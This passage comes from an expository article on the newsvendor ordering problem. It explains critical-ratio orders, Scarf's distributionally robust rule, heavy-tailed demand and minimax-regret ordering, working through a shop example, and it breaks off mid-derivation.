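# Ordering stock when demand is only partly known: robust newsvendor rules and distributionally robust optimisation

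## The ordering problem and its costs

The newsvendor problem is a model in operations research of a seller who must buy stock for a single selling period before knowing demand. It is named after the newspaper seller, who buys papers in the morning and may end the day with unsold, out-of-date copies or run out before everyone who wants one has bought it. Florists, bakers and fashion buyers face the same choice, as does a firm that must set its capacity before a season of uncertain demand.

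In the textbook version of the problem, the seller knows the probability distribution of demand, meaning how likely each level of demand is, and a short formula gives the best order. Real sellers know less. A shop may have only an average and a rough idea of the spread, a few months of sales records, or a forecast with a patchy track record. It can fit a distribution to this information and order as if that distribution were true. With a robust ordering rule, the seller instead considers every distribution that fits the known facts and picks the order that does best under the least favourable of them.

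The newsvendor problem predates its name. In *The mathematical theory of banking* (1888), Edgeworth studied how much cash a bank should hold against random withdrawals. Arrow, Harris and Marschak gave the problem its modern form for stocks of goods in *Optimal Inventory Policy* (1951).

### What a wrong order costs

Write q for the order quantity, the number of units the seller buys before the period starts, and D for demand, which is random at that moment. Two prices govern the outcome. The underage cost c_u is the money lost for each unit of demand that the seller cannot serve, and the overage cost c_o is the money lost for each unit left unsold. Once demand arrives, the cost of having ordered q is

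cost(q, D) = c_u·max(D − q, 0) + c_o·max(q − D, 0)

A seller cannot run short and have leftovers in the same period, so at most one of the two terms is positive. If the seller buys at price c, sells at price p and clears leftovers at salvage value s, then c_u = p − c is the margin lost on each missed sale and c_o = c − s is the loss on each leftover unit.

Suppose a shop buys a product at 10 and sells it at 50, and unsold units are worth nothing. Its underage cost is 40 per unit and its overage cost is 10. If it orders 130 units and 150 people want one, it misses 20 sales and the cost is 800. If only 90 people want one, 40 units are left unsold and the cost is 400. Demand averages 100, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 40.

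The margin is often too low a figure for c_u. A customer who finds an empty shelf may not come back, and a hospital that runs out of a drug loses far more than a markup. Arrow and colleagues therefore added a "depletion penalty", the amount that the organisation would pay to have the missing units. It consists of a lump sum for running out at all and a further charge for each missing unit. The charge per unit can be added to c_u. With the lump sum, however, the best stock level depends on how likely demand is to fall right at that level, so a single ratio of costs no longer determines the order. The standard model leaves the lump sum out. Arrow and colleagues also conceded that, outside purely commercial firms, such penalties can be estimated only roughly. c_u is therefore often a guess itself, although the literature on unknown demand mostly takes it as given.

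### The critical ratio

The best order comes from considering one more unit. Suppose demand comes in whole units and the seller already plans to stock q. If demand turns out to be greater than q, the extra unit finds a buyer and saves c_u. If demand is q or less, the extra unit stays on the shelf and costs c_o. Going from q to q + 1 therefore changes the expected cost by

c_o·P(D ≤ q) − c_u·P(D > q)

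When q is small this is negative, because the next unit will almost surely sell, and the seller should keep adding. As q grows, P(D ≤ q) can only rise, so the change moves from negative to positive once and never turns back. The seller should stop at the first q where the change is no longer negative, which, after a line of rearranging, is the smallest q with

P(D ≤ q) ≥ c_u / (c_u + c_o)

The fraction on the right is the critical ratio, η. *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) gives the rule in this form for whole-number demand. When demand is continuous, the inequality becomes an equality, and the best order is the η-quantile of demand, the level that demand stays at or below with probability η. MIT Sloan's lecture slides *The Newsvendor Model* apply this rule to a chip maker that has ten weeks before copycats arrive. The chip sells at $150 and costs $50, so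 η is 2/3, and with normally distributed demand of mean 150,000 and standard deviation 45,000, the firm should make about 169,350 chips.

For the shop, η = 40/50 = 0.8. It should stock enough to cover demand four times in five, well above average demand, because a missed sale costs four times as much as a leftover. At an order of 100, with normal demand, the next unit has an even chance of selling, so it brings an expected saving of 20 and an expected waste of 5. The two are equal, at 8 each, when the chance of selling the next unit has fallen to one in five.

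If demand is normal, the best order is μ + zσ, where μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation and z the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability 0.8, about 0.842. That gives 100 + 0.842 × 40, or about 133.7 units. The expected cost at that order is (c_u + c_o)·σ·φ(z), with φ(z) ≈ 0.28 the height of the normal curve at z, which comes to about 560. (A normal curve with these figures puts about 0.6% of its weight on negative demand. The error is too small to matter here.)

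| Order | Chance of covering demand | Expected unmet demand | Expected leftovers | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 16.0 | 16.0 | 798 |
| 120 | 69% | 7.9 | 27.9 | 596 |
| 133.7 | 80% | 4.5 | 38.1 | 560 |
| 150 | 89% | 2.0 | 52.0 | 601 |
| 180 | 98% | 0.3 | 80.3 | 817 |

Orders close to the best one add little cost, and a shop that orders 120 or 150 pays 6 or 7% more than it needs to. The extra cost rises quickly further away, and ordering the average demand, as many people would do by instinct, costs 42% more than the best order. Khanra and Soman, in *Sensitivity analysis of the newsboy model*, studied how such errors affect cost in general, with normal demand as their example, and concluded that the model is sensitive to them.

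When managers set a service level instead of costs, the same formula gives the cost ratio their choice implies. A manager who aims to cover all demand 95% of the time is acting as if a missed sale cost 19 times as much as a leftover. Arrow and colleagues pointed out that earlier writers had fixed the probability of meeting all demand in advance, and that any such choice depends on an implicit view of the damage a shortage does.

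The formula needs only one quantile of the demand distribution. This makes it easy to use, but the quantile can be hard to obtain because the mean and standard deviation do not determine it. With the same mean of 100 and standard deviation of 40, the shop's best order is 141.6 if demand is uniform, meaning every level in a range is equally likely, and 128.4 if demand is lognormal, which has a longer right tail.

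### Three kinds of ignorance

A seller may know the distribution of demand but not what demand will be. Economists usually call this situation risk. The critical ratio then determines which quantile of the distribution to order.

A second seller knows only some facts about the demand distribution, such as its mean or range. The ambiguity set contains every distribution consistent with those facts. *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (Das, Dhara and Natarajan, 2018) describes two cases. A firm launching a new product has no past demand data, so it bases the set on judgement. A firm with records can build the set from them, for instance by computing a few averages and keeping every distribution that matches. The worst-case expected cost of an order is its largest expected cost under any distribution in the set, and distributionally robust optimisation chooses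 the order that minimises this cost. If the set contains a single distribution, the result is the critical-ratio order. Scarf's rule, from 1958, is the classic solution when the seller knows only the mean and standard deviation.

The third seller's ambiguity set may be wrong. The seller might build it on a mean demand of 100 when the mean is really 85, or was 100 last spring and has since changed. The true distribution then lies outside the set, which is called misspecification, and a guarantee that covers every distribution in the set does not cover the true one.

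In *Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) took a year of daily demand for a drinking-water product and used each month's data to build 95% confidence intervals for the mean and variance. The next month's mean fell inside the interval in only 2 of 11 cases, and the next month's variance in 1 of 11. Some misses are normal because monthly averages vary by chance, but if demand had been steady and the days independent, the mean should have landed inside roughly five times in six. This is only one product, chosen as an illustration, but the gap is far too wide for chance alone to explain.

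Liu and colleagues separate two sources of the trouble. Estimation error comes from having too little data, and it fades as records accumulate. Distribution shift, where future demand differs from past demand, does not fade however long the record grows. To guard against both, they let the least favourable distribution lie outside the ambiguity set, at a price. The seller maximises

the minimum, over all distributions F, of [expected profit under F + α × distance from F to the set]

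where the distance is zero for any distribution in the set, and α expresses how much the seller trusts it. With a very large α, straying outside costs so much that only distributions in the set matter, and the method reduces to the ordinary robust one. As α falls towards zero the facts about demand lose all force. Zero demand becomes a free possibility, and the safest order is to buy nothing. Everything of practical interest lies between those ends, and the seller has to choose α.

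Whether to use an ambiguity set at all is disputed, and the survey *Robust Optimization Approaches in Inventory Management* (2024) gives the arguments on each side. Fitting a distribution and then optimising against it can give poor results, because fitted distributions are often inaccurate. But a robust rule that keeps only a few summary figures discards other information in the sales record, such as the shape of demand. Keeping only the mean and spread loses little information when a shop has ten observations, but a good deal when it has ten thousand.

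### Worst-case profit and worst-case cost

So far the seller has been minimising cost, while shopkeepers usually talk about profit. When the distribution is known the two come to the same thing. Units sold equal demand minus unmet demand. The seller earns the margin p − c on each unit sold and loses c − s on each leftover, so

profit = (p − c)·D − (p − c)·unmet demand − (c − s)·leftovers

The last two terms are exactly the cost defined earlier. Averaging over demand gives

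expected profit = (p − c)·μ − expected cost

Singh and Zhang (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Newsvendor with Moment Constraints*, apply the same algebra to the expected values. For the shop with normal demand, expected profit at the best order is 40 × 100 − 560 = 3,440. The shop would earn 4,000 on average if it could see demand before ordering, so the expected cost of ordering without knowing demand is 560.

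The first term does not depend on q, and for a single known distribution it drops out of the choice. With an ambiguity set it drops out only if every distribution in the set has the same mean. In that case the least favourable distribution for profit is also the least favourable for cost, and the two criteria pick the same order. Das and colleagues state the condition explicitly when they convert one problem into the other. With a fixed mean the problem also gets simpler, because expected leftovers equal q − μ plus expected unmet demand, and so

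expected cost = (c_u + c_o)·E[max(D − q, 0)] + c_o·(q − μ)

The shop's expected cost is 50 times the expected unmet demand plus 10 times (q − 100). Expected unmet demand is the only unknown in this formula, so a robust seller just needs to work out how large it could be.

If the mean is free to vary, the two criteria can lead to very different orders. If the shop knows only that demand will lie between 60 and 140, the worst case for profit is a demand of 60, because profit rises with demand. The order with the best worst-case profit is therefore 60, which guarantees a profit of 2,400. The worst case for cost is at one of the two ends of the range, and the cost is 40 × (140 − q) if demand is high or 10 × (q − 60) if it is low. These are equal at q = 124, where the worst-case cost is at its lowest, 640. If the shop also knows that mean demand is 100, the least favourable distribution for either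 criterion puts equal probability on 60 and 140. The worst-case expected cost is then 2,500 − 15q for any order in the range, and the best order under both criteria is 140.

One extra fact moves the cautious order to 140, from either 60 or 124 depending on the seller's criterion. Worst-case profit counts low demand as part of the risk, although the order can't change demand. That may suit a seller with rent to pay, but worst-case cost is more useful to one who wants to avoid ordering badly whatever the demand. A seller can also choose between these criteria without noticing. Liu and colleagues point to an earlier result for a seller who knows only intervals for the mean and variance and maximises worst-case profit. That seller's order is the same as if the mean were at the bottom of its interval and the variance at the top, so raising the upper end of the mean's interval doesn't change the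 order.

### Regret, and the order that past demand suggests

Expected cost is an imperfect measure of how well a seller has chosen because part of it is unavoidable. Even a shop that knew its distribution would have an expected cost of 560. Regret removes that part by counting only the extra expected cost of an order compared with the best order for the true distribution. If demand is normal, an order of 100 has a regret of about 238 (798 − 560), and an order of 150 has a regret of about 41. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, note that multiplying both unit costs by the same factor multiplies regret by that factor and leaves the critical ratio unchanged. They therefore set c_u + c_o = 1 and scale demand to lie between 0 and 1, so regret figures in such papers look very small until they are scaled back up.

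A shop that orders every week cares about cumulative regret, which is regret added up over a sequence of orders. In experiments, *In-Context Learning for Data-Driven Censored Inventory Control* (2026) computes a realised version by running a method and the best fixed order against the same stream of demands and summing the differences in cost. The best order may change from week to week, and the method then has to be compared with each week's own best order, which *Learning When to Restart* (2025) calls dynamic regret. If demand can change without limit, no method can keep dynamic regret growing more slowly than the number of weeks, so guarantees of slower growth always assume some bound on how much demand changes.

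The simplest rule for a seller with records is the empirical order, the quantity that would be best if past demands were the whole distribution. Researchers also call this rule sample average approximation. The seller applies the critical ratio using the share of past demands at or below q in place of the probability that demand is at most q. With η = 0.8 and ten past demands, the shop sorts them and orders the eighth smallest, although any quantity from the eighth to the ninth would have cost the same on that record. The rule assumes nothing about the shape of the demand distribution, but it needs records of what customers wanted to buy, and a till records only sales.

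## Ordering when only the mean and standard deviation are known

Some sellers have no sales records either. A buyer choosing coats for a new season may have one figure for average demand and another for how far such guesses usually miss. Gallego, Katircioglu and Ramachandran (2002), in *A Note on the Inventory Management of High Risk Items*, remark that these two guesses are often all that a firm uses to set its safety stock. The ambiguity set then contains every distribution of non-negative demand with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Scarf found the order with the lowest worst-case expected cost over this set in 1958, in *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*:

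q = μ + (σ/2)·(√(c_u/c_o) − √(c_o/c_u))

For the shop, c_u/c_o is 4, so the bracketed term is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the order is 100 + 20 × 1.5 = 130. Because the mean is fixed, this order also gives the highest worst-case profit. The rule treats μ and σ as exact, although most sellers have to estimate them.

### A short proof

Gallego and Moon published a very compact proof in *The distribution free newsboy problem* (1993). It starts from the distance between demand and the order, |D − q|. Since a seller never has both unmet demand and leftovers, this distance equals their sum, while D − q equals unmet demand minus leftovers. Adding and subtracting these two facts gives

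unmet demand = ½·(|D − q| + (D − q))

leftovers = ½·(|D − q| − (D − q))

Multiplying by the two unit costs and averaging over demand gives

expected cost = ½(c_u + c_o)·E|D − q| − ½(c_u − c_o)·(q − μ)

For the shop this is 25·E|D − q| − 15·(q − 100). The shape of the distribution affects only the first term, so the worst case is the distribution that maximises E|D − q|.

The average of a squared quantity is never smaller than the square of its average, because the difference between them is a variance. The average of (D − q)² is σ² + (q − μ)², whatever the shape of the distribution. Therefore

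E|D − q| ≤ √(σ² + (q − μ)²)

and the expected cost is at most

½(c_u + c_o)·√(σ² + (q − μ)²) − ½(c_u − c_o)·(q − μ)

The seller knows everything in this expression and can minimise it over q. Its slope is zero where

(q − μ)/√(σ² + (q − μ)²) = (c_u − c_o)/(c_u + c_o)

The right-hand side equals 2η − 1, which is 0.6 for the shop. Solving for q gives Scarf's rule, and substituting that order into the bound gives σ√(c_u·c_o). For the shop the bound is 40 × √400 = 800, so its expected profit is at least 4,000 − 800 = 3,200, provided the mean and standard deviation are right.

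### The least favourable demand

The bound would be too cautious if no distribution reached it. One does, and it is the one for which the distance |D − q| never varies. Demand then takes only two values, equally far above and below the order. Write r for √(σ² + (q − μ)²). The distribution is

- q − r, with probability ½·(1 + (q − μ)/r)
- q + r, with probability ½·(1 − (q − μ)/r)

This distribution has mean μ and standard deviation σ, as a line of algebra shows. At an order of 130, r is 50. Demand is 80 with probability 0.8, which leaves 50 units unsold, or 180 with probability 0.2, which means 50 missed sales. Averaged over both outcomes, leftovers and missed sales each cost 400.

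If the shop changes its order, the least favourable distribution changes too:

| Order | Least favourable demand | Worst-case expected cost | Expected cost if demand is normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 (50%) or 140 (50%) | 1,000 | 798 |
| 120 | 75 (72%) or 165 (28%) | 818 | 596 |
| 130 | 80 (80%) or 180 (20%) | 800 | 562 |
| 133.7 | 81 (82%) or 186 (18%) | 802 | 560 |
| 150 | 86 (89%) or 214 (11%) | 851 | 601 |
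| 180 | 91 (95%) or 269 (5%) | 1,036 | 817 |

If a shop knew that demand would be 80 or 180, with those probabilities, it would have no particular reason to order 130, because any order from 80 to 180 would cost it 800 on average. The reason to order 130 is that the average cost is then at most 800 under every distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. If the shop orders 120 or 150, the average cost is more than 800 under some of those distributions.

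For this shop, a buyer who assumes normal demand orders 133.7, and one who guards against every distribution with the same mean and standard deviation orders 130. The choice matters little, since ordering 130 adds only about 2 to the expected cost if demand is normal, and ordering 133.7 adds about 2 to the worst-case expected cost. The predicted costs differ much more, at 560 under the normal assumption and up to 800 without it.

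The rule limits cost but does not guarantee a level of service. If demand is normal, an order of 130 covers it 77% of the time, but under another distribution with the same mean and standard deviation the chance could be as low as 36%. To cover demand with probability at least β under every distribution in the set, a manager needs μ + σ√(β/(1 − β)) units, which is 180 for β = 0.8. Gallego and colleagues derive this limit from a classical probability inequality and suggest using it to cap orders that a normal formula has made too large. When σ exceeds μ√(β/(1 − β)), the limit becomes μ/(1 − β) and stops growing with σ.

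The same bound works beyond the single period. *Minimax Distribution Free Procedure for Inventory Models* reviews Gallego's use of it for a firm that reorders during the year, where demand during the delivery delay replaces D. Gallego and Moon extended the rule to cover a second chance to buy, a fixed charge per order, deliveries of random size, and several products that share a limited resource.

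### When the best order is zero

The lower of the two demand values, q − r, is negative when q is below (μ² + σ²)/(2μ), which is 58 for the shop. The bound from the proof still holds for these orders, but no possible distribution reaches it, because demand cannot be negative. Das and colleagues give the true worst-case distribution, which is the same for every order from 0 to 58. In it, demand is zero with probability σ²/(μ² + σ²), or 0.138 for the shop, and otherwise it is (μ² + σ²)/μ, or 116.

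Under this distribution each of the first 58 units sells with probability 0.862, so each one changes the worst-case expected cost by 0.138·c_o − 0.862·c_u. If η is above 0.138, this amount is negative, so the seller should buy at least 58 units. If η is below 0.138, each of these units adds to the cost. Later units add at least as much because the worst-case cost is convex, so the best order is zero. If η is exactly 0.138, all orders from 0 to 58 are equally good. The recommended order therefore jumps from 0 to 58 as η passes 0.138, and Scarf's formula also gives 58 at that value.

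The shop, with η at 0.8, is far from this region. At a unit cost of 10, it would order nothing only if the selling price were below 11.60.

Profit gives another way to see the cutoff. Du, Han and Zuluaga (2012), in *A distribution-free risk-reward newsvendor model*, split the best worst-case profit, as Scarf had done, into the margin on average demand and a loss that comes from not knowing demand. In the notation used here it is

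c_u·μ − σ√(c_u·c_o)

When the loss exceeds the margin, the seller is better off not trading. This happens when σ/μ, the coefficient of variation, is greater than √(c_u/c_o). At the shop's prices the limit is 2, which means a standard deviation of 200. Below the limit the order is 100 + 0.75σ, so the shop buys more as its uncertainty grows. With a standard deviation of 199 it should order 249 units, and with 201 it should order none. The guaranteed profit falls smoothly to zero as σ approaches the limit, so near the limit the choice makes little difference to the worst-case profit. A buyer with only a rough estimate of σ would still find the rule hard to apply there.

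Du and colleagues also gave a formula for a seller who dislikes variable profits and subtracts λ times the standard deviation of profit from expected profit. This penalty moves the order towards average demand, whether the order would otherwise be above or below it. With λ = 1 the shop would order about 119 units instead of 130, and with λ above roughly 1.9 it would order none.

### Comparison with orders for known distributions

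For a given critical ratio, both Scarf's rule and the normal formula set the order quantity a fixed number of standard deviations from the mean. In the table, the underage cost rises while the shop's mean, standard deviation and overage cost of 10 stay the same.

| Underage cost | Critical ratio | Scarf's order | Best order if demand is normal | Extra cost of Scarf's order if demand is normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
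| 10 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 40 | 0.8 | 130 | 134 | 0.4% |
| 90 | 0.9 | 153 | 151 | 0.1% |
| 190 | 0.95 | 183 | 166 | 7% |
| 990 | 0.99 | 297 | 193 | 85% |
| 9,990 | 0.999 | 732 | 224 | 369% |

For critical ratios between 0.5 and about 0.88, the rule gives a slightly smaller order than the normal formula, and the two orders stay close until the ratio passes 0.9. The rule's reputation for caution is therefore misleading at ordinary ratios.

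Scarf found much the same thing in 1958. He compared his rule with the best order for Poisson demand, a standard model for counts of independent customers, using a normal curve to approximate the Poisson distribution. According to Das and colleagues, the two orders were very close for critical ratios from 0.05 to 0.95, and above that range Scarf's was larger. In their version of his comparison, demand has a mean and variance of 50. Scarf's rule gives 65 units at a ratio of 0.95 and 85 at 0.99, while the normal curve gives 62 and 66. Gallego and Moon later measured the profit lost by using Scarf's rule when demand is normal, and found it insignificant over a wide range of ratios.

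Zhu, Zhang and Ye (2006), in *Newsvendor Optimization with Limited Distribution Information*, reused an example from Gallego and Moon in which demand has mean 900 and standard deviation 122. They found that the best order is 919 if demand is normal, 913 if gamma, 911 if lognormal and 926 if uniform. Scarf's rule gives 915. This is an easy test because demand varies little relative to its mean and the critical ratio is 0.56, so every reasonable order is near 900. The running example is harder, with a coefficient of variation of 0.4. There, an order of 130 costs about 621 if demand is lognormal, against a best possible 620. If demand is uniform, it costs 578, which is 4% more than the best possible 554.

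Scarf's rule does noticeably worse when demand is exponential, with a standard deviation equal to its mean. Wang, Glynn and Ye (2013), in *Likelihood Robust Optimization for Data-driven Problems*, proposed a method that uses the whole demand record, and they compared Scarf's orders with the best ones for exponential demand at critical ratios around 0.5. The gap was larger than in the earlier tests. Much of it arises because Scarf's rule gives an order of zero below the cutoff σ²/(μ² + σ²), which is 0.5 when σ equals μ. With a mean of 50, the best order for exponential demand near that ratio is about 35 units, and ordering nothing costs 44% more. Just above the cutoff, the rule gives 50 units, which is too many. At a ratio of 0.9 the orders are close, with 117 units under Scarf's rule and 115 under the best order.

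### High variability

The problem seen with exponential demand also arises with other distributions when σ is large relative to μ. *The distribution-free newsboy problem with resalable returns* (2005) adapts the rule to a mail-order retailer that can resell returned goods, and compares its orders with the optimal ones for normal, lognormal and uniform demand. The adapted rule performs well when the coefficient of variation (σ/μ) is at most 0.5, but is far from optimal when it is large.

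Such products are common in some industries. Gallego and colleagues report that semiconductor parts often have coefficients of variation above 2, and sometimes above 3. One of their products cost $5, sold for $10 and had a salvage value of $3. Weekly demand averaged 207 units with a standard deviation of 459, and was below 100 in nearly three-quarters of weeks. The ratio σ/μ is 2.2 and √(c_u/c_o) is about 1.6, so Scarf's rule gives an order of zero. On the same record, the empirical order of 100 units would have earned $63 a week, while an order of 467 units, based on a normal distribution, would have lost $291. The $63 is biased upward because the researchers chose and scored the empirical order on the same weeks.

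Their simulated product shows that ordering nothing can be reasonable when demand is this uncertain. The product costs $100, sells for $200, has a salvage value of $25 and carries a goodwill charge of $10 for each missed sale. Average demand is 100 units. When σ is 200, Scarf's rule gives an order of zero, while a seller who assumes lognormal demand orders 61 units. That seller earns about $1,806 if demand is lognormal, but loses about $115 if it follows a gamma distribution with the same mean and spread, and about $3,302 in the worst case. A seller confident that demand is lognormal gives up profit by following Scarf's rule, but one who only suspects it has some reason to stay out of the market.

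### Is a two-point worst case too unrealistic?

Scarf's rule guards against a worst case in which demand takes only two values, say 80 or 180 units, and no shop has demand like that. Wang and colleagues argue that a seller who guards against such a distribution may protect against the wrong scenarios and do badly in likelier ones, and that this flaw in the choice of model is hard to repair. Andersson, Jörnsten and colleagues (2013), in *A maximum entropy approach to the newsvendor problem with partial information*, object that the worst case is too unlikely. They write that a retailer entering California could order nothing for fear of a massive slide on the San Andreas Fault, but that most retailers would accept that risk. In their simulations, an order based on the maximum-entropy distribution, roughly the one that assumes least beyond the given mean and standard deviation, did better on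 average than Scarf's.

The numbers above weaken the first objection. The cost bound is reached at the two-point distribution, but the resulting order is nearly right for normal demand for most critical ratios. A stronger objection would be that no plausible demand makes Scarf's order the best one. Das and colleagues answer it by finding a single distribution for which the order is best at every critical ratio.

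The argument uses the slope of expected unmet demand. For a given distribution, ordering one more unit reduces expected unmet demand by the probability that the unit sells, so the slope at q is −P(D > q). A seller who knows the slope at every q therefore knows the whole distribution.

Now take W(q), the largest expected unmet demand that any distribution in the set gives at an order of q. For orders of at least 58, the proof above gives

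W(q) = ½·(√(σ² + (q − μ)²) − (q − μ))

A different two-point distribution reaches this value at each order. Suppose, however, that the whole curve belonged to one distribution, F*. Its slope would have to be −P(D > q) under F*, so the chance that demand is at most q would be

F*(q) = 1 + slope of W at q = ½·(1 + (q − μ)/√(σ² + (q − μ)²))

F* never falls as q grows and it approaches 1, so it is a proper distribution. Below 58, W is a straight line with slope −0.862, so F* stays at 0.138. Under F*, demand is zero with probability 0.138, is never between 0 and 58, and is spread smoothly above 58.

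The smooth part is a Student t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, centred on μ with scale σ/√2. Student t distributions are bell-shaped, like the normal, but give extreme values more probability, especially when the degrees of freedom are few. Das and colleagues call F* a censored Student t because every value below the cutoff becomes zero. The term does not refer to unrecorded sales here.

For every order quantity, the expected cost under F* equals the worst-case expected cost. A seller who assumed that demand followed F* and applied the critical-ratio formula would therefore always choose Scarf's order. For the shop, F*(130) = ½·(1 + 30/50) = 0.8, which equals its critical ratio. Demand above 200 has a probability of 3.6% under F*, against 0.6% under the normal curve. Demand above 400 would happen about once in 230 periods under F* and practically never under the normal curve.

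F* has the right mean but an infinite variance, so it lies outside the ambiguity set, even though it covers the worst cases of distributions that all have standard deviation σ. Its heavy tail is why Scarf's orders climb so fast in the table above. Under F*, the chance that demand exceeds q falls only as the inverse square of q's distance from the mean, so making a stockout 100 times less likely takes about ten times as much stock above the mean. Müller and Stoyan had already found the distribution for demand that may be negative, and Gallego had applied it to inventory. Das and colleagues extended it to non-negative demand and then to other ambiguity sets.

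### How heavy-tailed is real demand?

Scarf's order at a high critical ratio makes sense if very large demand is more common than a normal curve implies, and Das and colleagues collect evidence that it is. One group fitted 17 families of distributions to a year of demand for 36 spare parts at a European car maker, and heavy-tailed families often fitted best. In a study of 626 products at a North American retailer, normal and exponential distributions fitted poorly, but a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a level falls as a fixed power of that level, was a reasonable approximation. Researchers have also found power laws in sales of bestselling books, book demand in Italy and Netflix ratings, though they could not rule out a lognormal distribution for the bestsellers.

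Several of these studies describe differences between products. A power law across book titles means that a few titles sell far more than the rest. That is the relevant uncertainty for a publisher printing a first novel, but we can infer little from it about how much weekly demand varies for one established title. The spare-parts study is closer to the problem of ordering an established product.

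The evidence also raises a difficulty for Scarf's rule, which needs a finite standard deviation. A distribution with a power below 2 has no finite variance, and some of the estimated powers are close to 1, such as 1.04 for the Netflix ratings and 1.2 for books on Amazon. In such cases there is no true σ to put into the formula, and the standard deviation a seller computes from records tends to keep growing as the records get longer.

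### Replacing the variance with another moment

Das and colleagues therefore assume the seller knows the mean and the αth moment, which is the average of D^α, for some number α greater than 1. Choosing α = 2 gives Scarf's problem. A value below 2 allows heavier tails, including ones with infinite variance, and a value above 2 excludes some of the heavy tails that Scarf's set allows. To choose α, they suggest a statistical test of whether a given moment is finite. The test relies on the sample average of an infinite moment continuing to rise as the sample grows.

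For most values of α, the order has no simple formula. Das and colleagues used duality, a standard technique for such problems, to find upper and lower bounds on the worst-case cost that converge as the order grows. With these bounds they showed that a single distribution again makes the robust order best at every critical ratio, and that this distribution's tail follows a power law with power α. Its αth moment is infinite, as the variance is in Scarf's case. For every α, the best order is still zero over a range of low critical ratios.

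They then tried the rules on exponential, lognormal and Pareto (power-law) demand. Each had a mean and standard deviation of 50, so Scarf's rule gave the same order for all three, although their best orders differ widely at high critical ratios. Knowing a higher moment brought the robust order closer to the best one. At a critical ratio of 0.99998, the best order for lognormal demand is about 1,080 units. The robust order is about 1,390 if the seller knows the fifth moment and 1,913 if the seller knows the eighth, while Scarf's formula gives about 5,640. The eighth moment gives a closer order than the fifth only at still higher ratios. A ratio of 0.99998 means that a missed sale costs 50,000 times as much as a leftover, so the example illustrates the shape of the rules more than it describes ordinary shops. The seller would also need a reliable estimate of the fifth moment, which depends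 heavily on the few largest demands recorded.

Their last experiment tests what happens when a familiar distribution is slightly wrong. They mix it with a heavy-tailed one:

demand distribution = (1 − λ) × familiar distribution + λ × F*

Here λ is the share of contamination. One seller orders what is best for the familiar distribution and the other uses the robust order. The first does better when λ is 0 and the second when λ is 1, so Das and colleagues look for the λ at which their costs are equal. They report that this value falls rapidly towards zero as the critical ratio approaches 1, and conclude that at high service levels a small amount of contamination is enough to favour the robust order.

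How high the ratio must be becomes clear from working through the case of Scarf's rule and exponential demand with a mean of 50:

| Critical ratio | Best order for exponential demand | Scarf's order | Contamination at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 230 | 296 | 56% |
| 0.999 | 345 | 839 | 35% |
| 0.9999 | 461 | 2,550 | 16% |
| 0.99998 | 541 | 5,640 | 9% |

At a critical ratio of 0.99, which most retailers would consider high, Scarf's order is cheaper only if more than half of demand comes from the heavy-tailed distribution. Scarf's order is also optimal for that particular distribution, so a milder heavy tail would generally favour the order less. Scarf's order has a clear advantage only when a shortage costs thousands of times as much as a leftover, as it might for a critical spare part or an emergency drug.

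## Choosing between worst-case cost and worst-case regret

Scarf's rule guards partly against a cost that no order can avoid. When the shop orders 130, its least favourable demand is 80 or 180, and every order between those levels costs 800 on average. Ordering 130 therefore has zero regret in the case the rule was built for. A seller may care more about cases in which another order would have been much cheaper. The minimax-regret order is designed for those cases and makes the largest regret over the ambiguity set as small as possible.

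### When the seller knows only a range

Suppose the shop knows only that demand will lie between 40 and 200. Ordering 40 units gives the best worst-case profit, a guaranteed 1,600. If 200 customers arrive, the shop misses 160 sales and gives up 6,400 in profit.

The lowest worst-case cost again comes from the order at which the two ends of the range cost the same. That is 168 units, where each end costs 1,280. In general the order is

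q = η × top of the range + (1 − η) × bottom of the range

Minimising worst-case regret gives the same order as minimising worst-case cost. The ambiguity set includes distributions that put all their probability on a single level of demand. A seller who knew that level would order exactly that much and incur no cost, so the regret equals the whole cost. No other distribution can produce a larger regret, because regret never exceeds expected cost. The order of 168 is also optimal if demand is uniform between 40 and 200.

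A seller who finds the worst-case-profit order of 40 too gloomy could mix in some optimism. The Hurwicz criterion does this by maximising

λ × best-case expected profit + (1 − λ) × worst-case expected profit

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the seller's degree of optimism. It works badly when only a range is known. Each extra unit adds 40 to the best case and takes 10 from the worst, so the total changes by 50λ − 10 per unit. If λ is below 0.2 the shop should order 40, and if λ is above 0.2 it should order 200. Chen and Xie (2020), in *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Demand and Yield Randomness*, prove that the order jumps in this way, and they doubt that sellers can state their own λ precisely. When they built ambiguity sets from simulated data and chose λ by testing it on held-out observations, the Hurwicz orders usually earned a little less than the minimax-regret orders.

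### Where cost and regret part

Minimising worst-case cost and minimising worst-case regret lead to different orders once the seller knows something that rules out demand always being at one end of the range. Suppose the shop learns that mean demand is 100. The worst case for cost is now a demand of 40 with probability 0.625 or 200 with probability 0.375. Under that distribution, expected cost falls as the order rises to 200, so the order with the lowest worst-case cost is 200. If demand is always 100, which also fits the known mean, that order leaves 100 units unsold and has a regret of 1,000.

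The minimax-regret order is about 147, and its regret is never more than 467. The price is a higher worst-case cost, 1,467 against 1,000.

Savage formalised regret in *The theory of statistical decisions* (1951), and Kasugai and Kasegai applied it to ordering in 1961. *Expected Value of Distribution Information for the Newsvendor Problem* (Yue, Chen and Wang, 2006) treats the case of a known mean and standard deviation. As the title suggests, regret is also what the seller would gain by learning the true distribution before ordering. If a shop's worst regret is 467, market research can be worth at most 467 per period on average.

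In *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Partial Information*, Perakis and Roels (2008) gave a general method for finding the minimax-regret order. They proved that, for any convex ambiguity set, the largest regret from ordering too little equals the largest regret from ordering too much at that order. A set is convex if every mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set.

### The order for a known mean and standard deviation

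Take an order q and compare it with a larger order y. The extra y − q units save c_u each if they sell and cost c_o each if they do not. In the worst case, demand either reaches y, so that all the extra units sell, or stays at or below q, so that none do. The regret of having ordered q instead of y is then

(y − q) × [(c_u + c_o)·P(D ≥ y) − c_o]

The seller does not know P(D ≥ y), but the mean and standard deviation limit it. For y above the mean it is at most σ²/(σ² + (y − μ)²), by the same inequality that gives the service limit for Scarf's rule. For the shop, the largest regret from ordering too little is therefore

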